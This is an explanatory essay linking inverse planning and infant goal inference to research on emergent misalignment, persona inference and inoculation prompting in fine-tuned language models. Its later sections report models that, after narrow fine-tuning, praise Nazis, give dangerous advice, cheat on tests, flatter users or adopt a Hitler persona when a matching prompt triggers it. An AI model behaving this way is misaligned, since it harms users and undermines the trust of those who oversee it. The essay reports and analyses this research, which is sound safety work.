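Real demonstrations allow many more goals than three positions on a table. Someone who puts a spatula and then a brush in a pot may want the utensils upright, sorted by size, or just out of the way. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to propose explanations. Each explanation is a short program that specifies goals, the order of subgoals and any constraints, and can be applied to a new scene.

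A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstrations would be if the program described what the person wanted. These scores are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and the language model's proposals in effect supply the prior.

The planner considers both the person's strategy, such as which object to move first, and the movements that carry it out, with a separate β for each. It also generates strategies the person could have used but didn't, to determine whether a detour was avoidable.

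An explanation also scores higher if it rules out other likely behaviour. Suppose someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, and only one in twenty ordinary ways of moving it there would keep it upright. The demonstration is then about twenty times as probable if keeping the mug upright was part of the goal. The language model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the planner scores them again. The result only approximates a posterior, since the planner can't score an explanation that the language model never proposes.

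Zandonati and colleagues compared the system with a version in which the language model refined its own explanations without the planner's scores. The table shows how often each succeeded in new scenes. The tasks were to rearrange flat shapes in a simulated world, and the harder set added tasks with rules such as "if there is a triangle, move the circles".

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success with planner's scores | Success without them |
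|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial and rule-based | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate with the planner's scores but hardly changed it without them. The language model could suggest plausible goals, but it seems to have made little use of the extra evidence until the planner calculated the likelihoods.

The system had to learn four long sorting and tidying tasks on a real robot arm. It found the right explanation for three of the four from a single demonstration, while the version without scores found none. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved what the person had intended in 57 per cent of new scenes, compared with 10 per cent without the scores. The abstract gives a smaller improvement of 28 percentage points, perhaps because the comparison is with a stronger version. These figures cover only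 the plans, which the arm sometimes failed to carry out because it missed or dropped an object.

Ordinary imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, trains a system to reproduce the demonstrator's actions directly. According to Zandonati and colleagues, it usually takes hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task and can fail when the layout changes. They did not train such a system on their own tasks, so their results show how much the planner's scores contribute but not how much the method outperforms behaviour cloning.

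### Giving machines the infant experiments

In 2021, two groups turned experiments on infants' looking times into tests for machines. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses simple shapes moving around a grid. A machine is shown eight trials of an agent's behaviour and then two possible endings, and passes if it rates the unexpected ending as more surprising. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

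*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses three-dimensional scenes with ramps, gaps and doors. In some, an agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to show either a wall or nothing that would justify the jump. To find the missing wall surprising, an observer has to infer the constraint from the action and the goal.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on thousands of similar animations and then tested them. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues later tested an inverse-planning program in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). The table shows the scores on five of the tasks.

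| What the machine should expect | Inverse-planning program | Neural networks from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to its preferred object even in a new place | 99.7% | 26–48% |
| Different agents may prefer different objects | 99.2% | 48–50% |
| An agent may settle for another object if it can't reach its favourite | 99.7% | 74–82% |
| An agent that has been efficient, but not one that hasn't, will stay efficient | 96.6% | 50–74% |
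| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way to the object | 99.7% | 47–63% |

Two of the networks tended to predict that an agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The network that scored 26 per cent had learned where the agent usually went instead of which object it wanted, so it expected the agent to return to the same place. The networks were small and trained only on the benchmark's animations, and their scores are weak evidence about current models. Hein and Diepold soon reported in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* that a video transformer, a newer kind of network, came closer to infants' expectations, though it still made errors.

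A neural network did reasonably well on AGENT when the test scenes resembled its training scenes, but struggled with new kinds of scene. A program that combined inverse planning with a physics simulator did better on the new kinds. Shu and colleagues conclude that a machine needs some representation of how agents plan, whether built in or learned.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program infers β separately for each agent, along with the agent's goal. If an agent keeps taking needless detours, the program lowers its estimate of that agent's β and assigns a higher probability to further detours. This could explain why infants in the 1995 experiment preferred neither path after watching needless jumps. But a careless agent would be unlikely to make the same jump every time, and Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds still expected a ball to move efficiently after it had jumped needlessly.

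The program's high scores show that inverse planning is enough to make these judgements, but not that infants make them that way. The program received the exact positions of the shapes and a hand-written description of how they could move, and the benchmark's correct answers already reflect a theory of what infants expect. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested part of that theory by showing the benchmark to 11-month-olds, and found that the infants expected agents to direct their actions towards objects. The neural networks in the study showed no sign of understanding the motives behind the actions, according to a summary by the Association of American Universities.

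### Telling goals from mistakes

All the inverse-planning programs assume that the agent is at least roughly competent. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an observer can't distinguish an agent's goals from its failures of rationality by behaviour alone. The difficulty that Ng and Russell identified is worse when both the agent's reward function and its rationality are unknown.

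The walker who turned left at the fork provides a simple example. Reaching café A takes 2 units of effort by the left road and 6 by the right, and reaching café B takes the reverse. If β can be negative, meaning that the walker tends to choose the worse option, two opposite explanations fit equally well:

Wants café A, β = 0.5: P(left) = exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.88

Wants café B, β = −0.5: P(left) = exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) = 0.88

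Watching more left turns at this fork wouldn't help, since they are equally probable under both explanations. Other situations might rule out this particular pair, but some rival explanation will always remain. The choice rule depends only on the product of β and Q, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. An agent that competently pursues a goal would therefore behave the same as one that wants the opposite and reliably gets it wrong.

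The choice between the two explanations matters more for imitation than for prediction. Either one can be used to predict the walker, but a competent learner who adopts the walker's goal would go to café A under the first explanation and café B under the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough, in general, to infer its goals. The explanation that the agent wants to do whatever it does can be about as simple as any, and an accurate account of a person's goals and biases is likely to be more complicated.

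Extra assumptions can make it possible to infer the goal. The prior that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put on β allows only positive values, which excludes a walker who consistently acts against their own goal. Limiting the candidate goals to destinations and a few subgoals excludes the goal of doing whatever one happens to do. Neither assumption settles whether a particular detour was a mistake or part of the goal. Assuming that β stays the same across trips helps, because someone who took the shortest route on twenty other trips is less likely to have made a mistake on this one.

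We can also estimate β from cases where the goal is known. If a walker who has told us she is going to café A takes the short road 88 per cent of the time, β is about 0.5, and we can use that value to interpret her other trips. But this assumes that she told us the truth and that she is equally reliable elsewhere. Infants might make a similar estimate from their own actions, if they know what they want when they reach for a toy. They would then have to assume, like Chung and colleagues' robot, that other people are like them.

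## Language models fine-tuned on insecure code, with and without a harmless reason

The lamp experiments kept an adult's movement the same and changed whether her hands were free. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues did something similar with language models, keeping the fine-tuning responses the same and changing the reason for giving them.

Researchers fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of a user asking for help with a programming task. In every example, the response is code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the response doesn't mention. GPT-4o then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these included praise for Nazis, false statements of fact and dangerous medical advice. This is emergent misalignment, broad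 harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The researchers had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values, and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 that the team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6 per cent is therefore a better estimate of how far the change had spread. Several later studies reuse the eight questions, which makes their rates look high.

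### The same code, requested for a class

Two more sets of examples helped to narrow down the cause. The first paired the same prompts with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so practice at programming was not responsible. The second kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students on a secure coding course what a vulnerability looks like. Models trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the code an innocent explanation.

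Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. They also ran it with bad security advice instead of code, on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight questions. For the last column, they put each question in a classroom-style prompt that resembled the training examples.

| Model | Responses in training | Trained with no reason given | Trained with a teaching request | Trained with a teaching request, classroom-style questions |
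|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code, about 4,500 examples | 57.7% | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code, about 5,900 examples | 35.8% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice | 56.3% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad security advice | 51.4% | 0.4% | 3.3% |

Giving a harmless reason for the insecure code nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the ordinary questions in all four comparisons. Without a reason, the rate of misaligned answers was less stable, at 58 per cent for one set of insecure code and 36 per cent for a very similar set.

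Other models have been harder to shift with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, but did not test requests for insecure code for a class. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned from the insecure code in both training runs. Nadaf found that the judged answers of a 14-billion-parameter model did not vary with the framing of the request.

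However, Qwen3-32B changed a great deal after fine-tuning on bad advice in plain English. Smaller models may often fail to detect that code is insecure, much as preschoolers miss an awkward grip on a hammer, in which case they can't infer malice from the flaw.

### Working out who wrote a text

One explanation for these results starts from the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) that a good text predictor has to infer what sort of author produced the text so far. To demonstrate this, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe a set of statements called A, some believe a different set called B, and the rest believe both. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without identifying the author. After several statements from A, a reader should expect more from A but can't be certain, because an author who believes both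 sets might have written them.

Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next statement in 10,000 of these articles. About halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. A perfect Bayesian observer who had read five statements would also be right 98 per cent of the time, if A and B are the same size and don't overlap. When Andreas set the network's state to its average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

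A predictor like this in effect averages over authors:

P(next text | text so far) = Σ P(next text | author, text so far) × P(author | text so far)

The formula sums over kinds of author. It has the same form as the formula for predicting where a walker will go next, which sums over the walker's possible goals.

In the encyclopedia example, the network makes inferences within a single article and starts over with the next one. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so its effects persist in every later conversation.

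### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many kinds of characters, or personas. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and this training makes some versions of that character more probable than others. The Assistant is a character in the text the model writes, so one can call the Assistant malicious without calling the program malicious.

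Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code may be malicious, sarcastic or incompetent, but probably isn't a capable and honest assistant. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, the person who provides it is only being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

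The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as conditioning. Each example is evidence that raises the probability of the characters that would have produced it and lowers the probability of the others. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

If the rule is right, fine-tuning on text about a villain should affect a model less than fine-tuning on a villain's answers to questions, because people who write about villains usually aren't villains themselves. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. Fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on prompts and responses derived from the same documents did. A simpler explanation is that the prompts and responses look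 more like the test for misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice did not produce it. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, which makes sense if ridiculous advice suggests that the adviser is joking, while plausible bad advice suggests an intent to deceive. Models trained on the cartoonish advice did give more absurd or satirical answers, but the researchers classed those answers as incoherent, so the scoring may account for some of the difference.

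Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad answers. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes named a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona. This suggests that the persona may have caused the bad answers, although a model can also write about a persona that didn't cause its answers.

### Why a class request might work like a blanket

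On the persona account, the class request explains the insecure code, just as the blanket explains the head touch in the lamp experiment.

Suppose there are only two kinds of author, helpful and malicious, and that the malicious kind has a prior of 0.01. When a user asks for ordinary code, a malicious author writes insecure code with probability 0.98 and a helpful author does so with probability 0.02. After one insecure response, the probability of malice is:

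No reason given: (0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.33

A second example raises it to 0.96. But if the user wants insecure code for a class, a helpful author writes it with probability 0.98 as well:

Class request: (0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.01

The probability stays at 0.01 however many examples follow, because both kinds of author would have written the same thing.

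The analogy is inexact because a blanket limits what the adult can do, whereas a request for insecure code for use in a class leaves secure code just as easy to write. The request changes what a helpful author has reason to do, much as if someone had asked the adult to light the lamp with her head.

Psychologists counted how many infants copied the head touch itself, while tests of emergent misalignment look for harmful answers on other subjects. Infants and models match less well on the copied behaviour. If the class request had fully explained the code away, a model should return to secure code once nobody is asking for flaws, just as infants who have seen the blanket mostly use only their hands. But *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the class version still wrote insecure code. The request seems to limit what else a model learns from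 the insecure code more than it stops the model from learning to write such code.

### Does fine-tuning weigh evidence like Bayes' rule?

In the calculation above, two examples without a reason are enough to make malice very probable, and the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training to see when misalignment appeared. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no significant misalignment after about 1,000 examples, although it had already learned at least 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Its misalignment then rose sharply.

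This is hard to explain if evidence about the author accumulates steadily. Perhaps training first changes how the model writes code and only later changes the Assistant's behaviour in general, but Bayes' rule doesn't explain why the changes would happen in that order.

Literal Bayesian updating would also make the effect of the class request very fragile. If each response were 0.1 per cent more probable from a malicious author than from a helpful one, 6,000 examples would raise the probability of malice from 0.01 to 0.80. A request is unlikely to balance the two probabilities that precisely. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to treat each example as independent evidence.

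A smaller imbalance of this kind might still explain the misaligned answers to classroom-style questions. Claude, another company's model, had written the insecure code, and GPT-4.1 would have answered the same requests differently. Dubiński and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure code in response to the class requests, then fine-tuned it on that code. Misaligned answers to the classroom-style questions fell from 8 per cent to zero. The request now explained the code almost perfectly, since it had prompted the same model to write it. This doesn't explain why the remaining misalignment had been nearly absent from ordinary questions. If training had changed the Assistant's character, the change should have appeared there too.

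In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does not depend on the reason being harmless. They propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, and that training in an unusual context mostly alters a local persona specific to that context. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 standing instructions. The further an instruction moved a model's internal state from its default before training, the more the new behaviour depended on that instruction afterwards. The average correlation was 0.72 for one type of model and 0.59 for the other.

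If class requests work this way, they leave the evidence of malice in place and confine its effects to classrooms. Confinement alone would therefore predict a high rate of misaligned answers to classroom-style questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 8 per cent of these questions after training with class requests, compared with 64 per cent after training with no reason given. Confinement may account for the 8 per cent, but something else must account for most of the reduction.

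### Old bird names and odd tastes

Fine-tuning on harmless text can change a model broadly, although emergent misalignment might still have a cause specific to harm. Fine-tuning on insecure code might undo some of a chat model's training to avoid harmful responses. In the harmless case, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this induced a 19th-century persona. Marks and colleagues give an example in which the model stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889.

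Undoing safety training wouldn't explain an answer that leaves out a dozen states. The persona account explains it easily, because someone who uses old names for birds is more likely than most people to be writing in the 19th century. It also predicts that most of the shift should disappear if the training prompts had asked what an old field guide called each bird, because a modern author would have given the same names.

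Tan and colleagues report a more awkward case, in which models fine-tuned on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Perhaps people who say they have such unpopular tastes tend to be contrary, and contrary people say worse things on other subjects. But it would have been just as easy to explain why the models became whimsical, if that had happened instead.

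A stronger test is to predict the side effects of training data beforehand. Ye and colleagues used automated search to build thousands of datasets that look ordinary but have surprising effects on a model. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict what 64 datasets would do. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials and a leading language model in 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Since the search favoured surprising datasets, people would probably do better on ordinary ones. Still, asking what sort of character would write a response helps only if people know which traits go together in the text the model learned from, and their intuitions about that may be poor.

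*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account also doesn't specify how consistent the new character should be. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Some misaligned answers would then result from this damage and be weak evidence of what sort of author the training data suggested.

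### Is this inverse planning?

Persona inference and inverse planning both use Bayes' rule to infer a hidden cause of behaviour, and in both, circumstances that explain the behaviour can weaken the evidence for that cause. In inverse planning, the hidden cause is a goal, and the likelihood comes from a planner that weighs the person's options. In persona inference, the hidden cause is a kind of character, and the likelihood is how often that kind of character would respond to a similar prompt in a similar way. A language model can learn this likelihood from the statistics of text, without costs, a planner or β.

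The bird names are a clear case of inferring a hidden cause that involves no planning. A Victorian naturalist used the usual name of the time, without weighing the effort of using one name against another. A doctor reasons in the same way when inferring measles from a rash, since no planning produced the rash.

Insecure code is harder to classify because authors can choose to write it for a purpose. The calculation for the class request assumed the probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, but a planner could derive them. Suppose a helpful author loses 4 units of value by giving a user the wrong kind of code, and β is 1. This author writes insecure code with probability exp(−4) / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.02, when asked for ordinary code, and with probability 0.98 when asked for insecure code for a class. A malicious author who wants users to have security holes prefers to write insecure code when the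 user plans to run it.

A planner can also give a different answer from the one assumed earlier. Code that students only study hurts nobody, so a malicious author might not care whether it is secure and would write insecure code half the time. Insecure code would then be mild evidence of helpfulness, and one example would lower the probability of malice from 0.01 to 0.005. Existing experiments can't detect this difference, because the rate of misaligned answers after training with a class request is already close to zero.

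Andreas's own account comes closer to planning, because in it authors have beliefs and desires, form intentions and then write. But a language model could learn how desires relate to words from examples alone, without assuming that authors choose efficient ways to get what they want.

The effect of fine-tuning would count as inverse planning only if it depended on the options the code's author had and how hard each one was, even where the model couldn't have learned the answer from similar text. Researchers could test this with an invented programming language, described in the training prompts. The insecure responses would always be the same, but the description would vary how hard it was to write the code safely. Safe code might take one extra word or forty extra lines, or the language might have no safe method.

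To an inverse planner, a security flaw is the strongest evidence of bad intent when one word would have prevented it. The flaw is weaker evidence when safe code would have taken forty lines, since an author might skip them out of laziness, and it is almost no evidence when there was no safe method. This last condition matches the blanket more closely than the class request does, because it removes an option without changing what the user wants. If the rate of misaligned answers fell in the same order, it would be hard to explain by persona inference based only on familiar pairings of prompts and responses. A model might have learned from ordinary text that people skip tedious precautions without meaning harm. But to apply that to a new programming language, it would have to work out how much effort each option takes, which is a large part of what a planner does.

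## Fine-tuning prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted behaviour during training to keep a model from picking it up. In October 2025, two groups of researchers reported that this can work even if the request doesn't give a good reason, such as a teacher needing insecure code for a class.

Suppose a developer has thousands of programming answers that would teach a model useful Python, except that they cheat by working only on the test case in the prompt. The developer keeps the answers but adds a sentence to every training prompt asking for code that passes this one test and fails on other inputs. When the developer leaves that sentence out after fine-tuning, the model cheats less than it would have if trained on the original prompts.

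One of the most effective sentences, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", gives no harmless reason for a bad response. It could still explain one, because an obedient assistant playing a villain would write the same thing as a real villain. The response would then be weak evidence of how the assistant behaves without that instruction. But the model may instead have learned to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the instruction. A test without the instruction can't distinguish these possibilities, since the model would behave well either way.

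### Separating Spanish from capital letters

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method with two harmless traits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems so that every training response had both traits. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different requests in the training prompts. The table shows how the copies later answered unrelated questions when told only to be helpful and concise.

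| Request during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copy trained without a request mostly learned both traits. The copies trained with a request for one trait mostly showed only the other, although no training response had shown it alone. The traits separated less cleanly when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers. The copy trained with requests for Spanish then answered in capitalised English only 35 per cent of the time.

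Tan and colleagues also used the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence with GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and unpopular tastes. The sentence greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three. For insecure code, a more specific description of a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked. Neither a similar description that left out the errors nor a meaningless string of characters worked.

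A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still learn something useful from flawed examples. In one experiment, every training answer was a program that cheated on its test. Training with two of the four prompts that asked for cheating produced a model that solved more problems correctly than before training. The model had presumably learned to follow the format and write valid Python without learning as much of the cheating. Four unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well.

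Their other experiments concerned restaurant reviews, sycophancy and rudeness. Reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings in the training data and low ratings in the test data. Telling the model about this pattern during training recovered most of the lost accuracy, while naming food or shoe size instead did much worse. In the sycophancy experiment, users' proposed answers to maths problems were always right, which taught the model to agree with everyone. Most requests to treat the user's answer as correct reduced this tendency. Requests to praise the user made the model praise less, but it still agreed with wrong answers. Four of five requests for mean or harassing replies made a model trained on hostile online arguments less hostile.

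### The original model as a prior

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of how a request can explain a trait away. They start with a common way of training models on rewards. A model's policy, π(y | x), is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The ideal trained policy is the one that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

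Here r is the reward, and E[r] is its average over the responses the policy produces. The original policy is π₀. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original and is zero only if the two are identical. The number β sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can solve this equation for r and put the result into the first expression, which becomes

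β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never above zero. The total is therefore largest when π equals π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original policy acts as the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

This β is a training penalty and is unrelated to how rational a demonstrator is. It also works in the opposite direction from the rationality parameter, since a larger penalty weakens the influence of the rewards and keeps the trained model close to the original. *How to post-train on a surrogate*, however, uses β for the inverse of Bhalla and colleagues' penalty.

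Fine-tuning on fixed responses has no explicit reward, so Bhalla and colleagues work out which reward would make the training responses ideal. If q(y | x) is the distribution of those responses, the implied reward is, apart from a constant,

r(x, y) = β × log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

A response earns a high reward if it is much more common in the training data than in the original model's output. Adding a request s to the prompt changes the original probability of each response from π₀(y | x) to π₀(y | x, s). The implied reward becomes

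r_s(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × (log π₀(y | x, s) − log π₀(y | x))

again apart from a constant. The more the request raises the probability of a response, the less reward remains for training to supply.

For example, suppose a model writes insecure code 2 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the training responses are insecure. If the prompts don't ask for insecure code, training has to multiply the odds of it by 2,401 to match the responses. The table shows what happens with requests of different strengths, assuming training multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the request is there.

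| Insecure code before training, with the request | Factor by which training raises the odds | Insecure code after training, without the request |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,401 | 98% |
| 50% | 49 | 50% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 10% |
| 98% | 1 | 2% |

The assumption matters a great deal, and it doesn't follow from the derivation. Under Bhalla and colleagues' formula, the ideal policy in every row is to write insecure code 98 per cent of the time when the request is present. A model could reach this ideal by learning to write insecure code only after the request. It would then do so 2 per cent of the time without the request, even in the top row, where the request explained nothing.

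The formula also describes where ideal training would end, but fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop early or settle on a different solution.

Wichers and colleagues have a simpler theory that includes the missing assumption as a number, k:

change without the request = k × (level in the training responses − level the request elicits before training)

Everything the model learns with the request present carries over to prompts without it if k is 1, and nothing does if k is 0. An unwanted trait can therefore stay rare on prompts without the request for two reasons. The request may already have elicited the trait, leaving little to learn, or k may be low because the trait has come to depend on the request.

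Wichers and colleagues estimated k by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on responses with pairs of traits, such as playfulness and brevity, then rating eight traits with and without the request. The estimates were consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. The theory also accounted for a failure in which asking for playfulness while training on empathetic, playful responses kept the model from learning either trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the request had elicited both.

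### Do stronger requests protect better?

If k is about the same for every request, requests that elicit a trait more strongly before training should suppress it more afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this by trying each request on the model before fine-tuning with it.

| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation between eliciting the trait and preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on ambiance in reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
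| Harassment | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Cheating on tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |

The correlations are all in the predicted direction, but the prompts behind them include neutral and unrelated instructions as well as real requests. Part of each correlation may arise only because relevant requests work better than irrelevant ones, which is a weaker claim than saying that protection rises steadily with how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour.

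Prompts that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training do not always protect better against it. None of the requests to cheat got Qwen 2 to cheat before training, but training with them still reduced its cheating afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think the untrained model was not following instructions. An example of cheating in the prompt elicited no cheating from Mixtral but still protected it fairly well. In the sycophancy experiment, three instructions elicited a lot of agreement but protected poorly. Telling the model to "respond" instead of "behave" as if the user's answer were right removed much of the benefit.

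*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with emergent misalignment. Asking the original models for bad advice or general malice often failed to elicit either, perhaps because the models refused. Asking them to play a villainous adviser elicited more of this behaviour.

Counting bad answers may be the wrong measure, though. Bhalla and colleagues' formula depends on how probable the training responses are, and a request can make them much more probable even if the model still usually refuses. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Shifting the Gradient* for a set of extremely malicious responses, using the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each successive token, or piece of text. Requests for evil lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral instructions raised it slightly, to 3.83. A reduction of 0.34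 per token makes a 100-token response roughly a thousand trillion times as probable, but still very improbable.

Tan and colleagues ran a test that kept the request the same and changed only the model's expectations. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German responses under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they paired the same German responses with "You are a helpful assistant" instead, the model switched to German under the Bob prompt. The Alice prompt did not provide protection when the researchers skipped the first stage, so its wording alone was not enough, and the model had to have already learned to expect German under that prompt.

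This is strong evidence that prior expectations matter. The evidence was less clear in another version, where Alice used capitals and Bob spoke Spanish. The Bob prompt protected the model about as well as a plain request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt protected it less well than a plain request for capitals.

One result about owls fits the account badly. When GPT-4.1 writes lists of numbers under an instruction to love owls, fine-tuning another copy of the model on those lists makes it name the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. An instruction to love owls during this fine-tuning prevented the change, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. This is hard to reconcile with the account because an instruction to hate owls is a poor explanation for behaviour that comes from loving them. Tan and colleagues suspect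 that the model had learned to give the word "owl" more prominence. If so, any instruction that mentions owls would account for that prominence.

### A harmless reason or a condition for misbehaving

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares some feature with the training examples. Prompts that don't ask for bad behaviour test an inoculated model better than prompts that tell it to be evil, since the original model might also misbehave on those. If the model had learned that the assistant was only following orders, it should be honest when told to be.

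Fine-tuning with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour often doesn't confine the behaviour to that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing the model as a "malicious, evil assistant". These models gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back.

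A second experiment used 90 questions about personal matters, such as favourite composers, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. After fine-tuning on these and 3,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 personal ones. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them claimed to be Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100 per cent with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced a 90 per cent rate in others.

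If the models had learned that the instruction was the reason for the odd answers, the opposite instruction should not have triggered those answers. They seem to have learned to respond partly to the instruction's wording. But another instruction, to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century might have, worked much better. It suppressed the Hitler answers in every model, and they came back only with very similar instructions. This instruction may have explained the answers better, since Hitler was such a person.

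An internal state appears to trigger the unwanted behaviour, and various prompts can produce that state, including some that look unlike the request used in training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried many instructions on inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 per cent when told to be malicious. To predict which other instructions would bring the behaviour back, Kwon and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal state under each one was to its average state during training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text.

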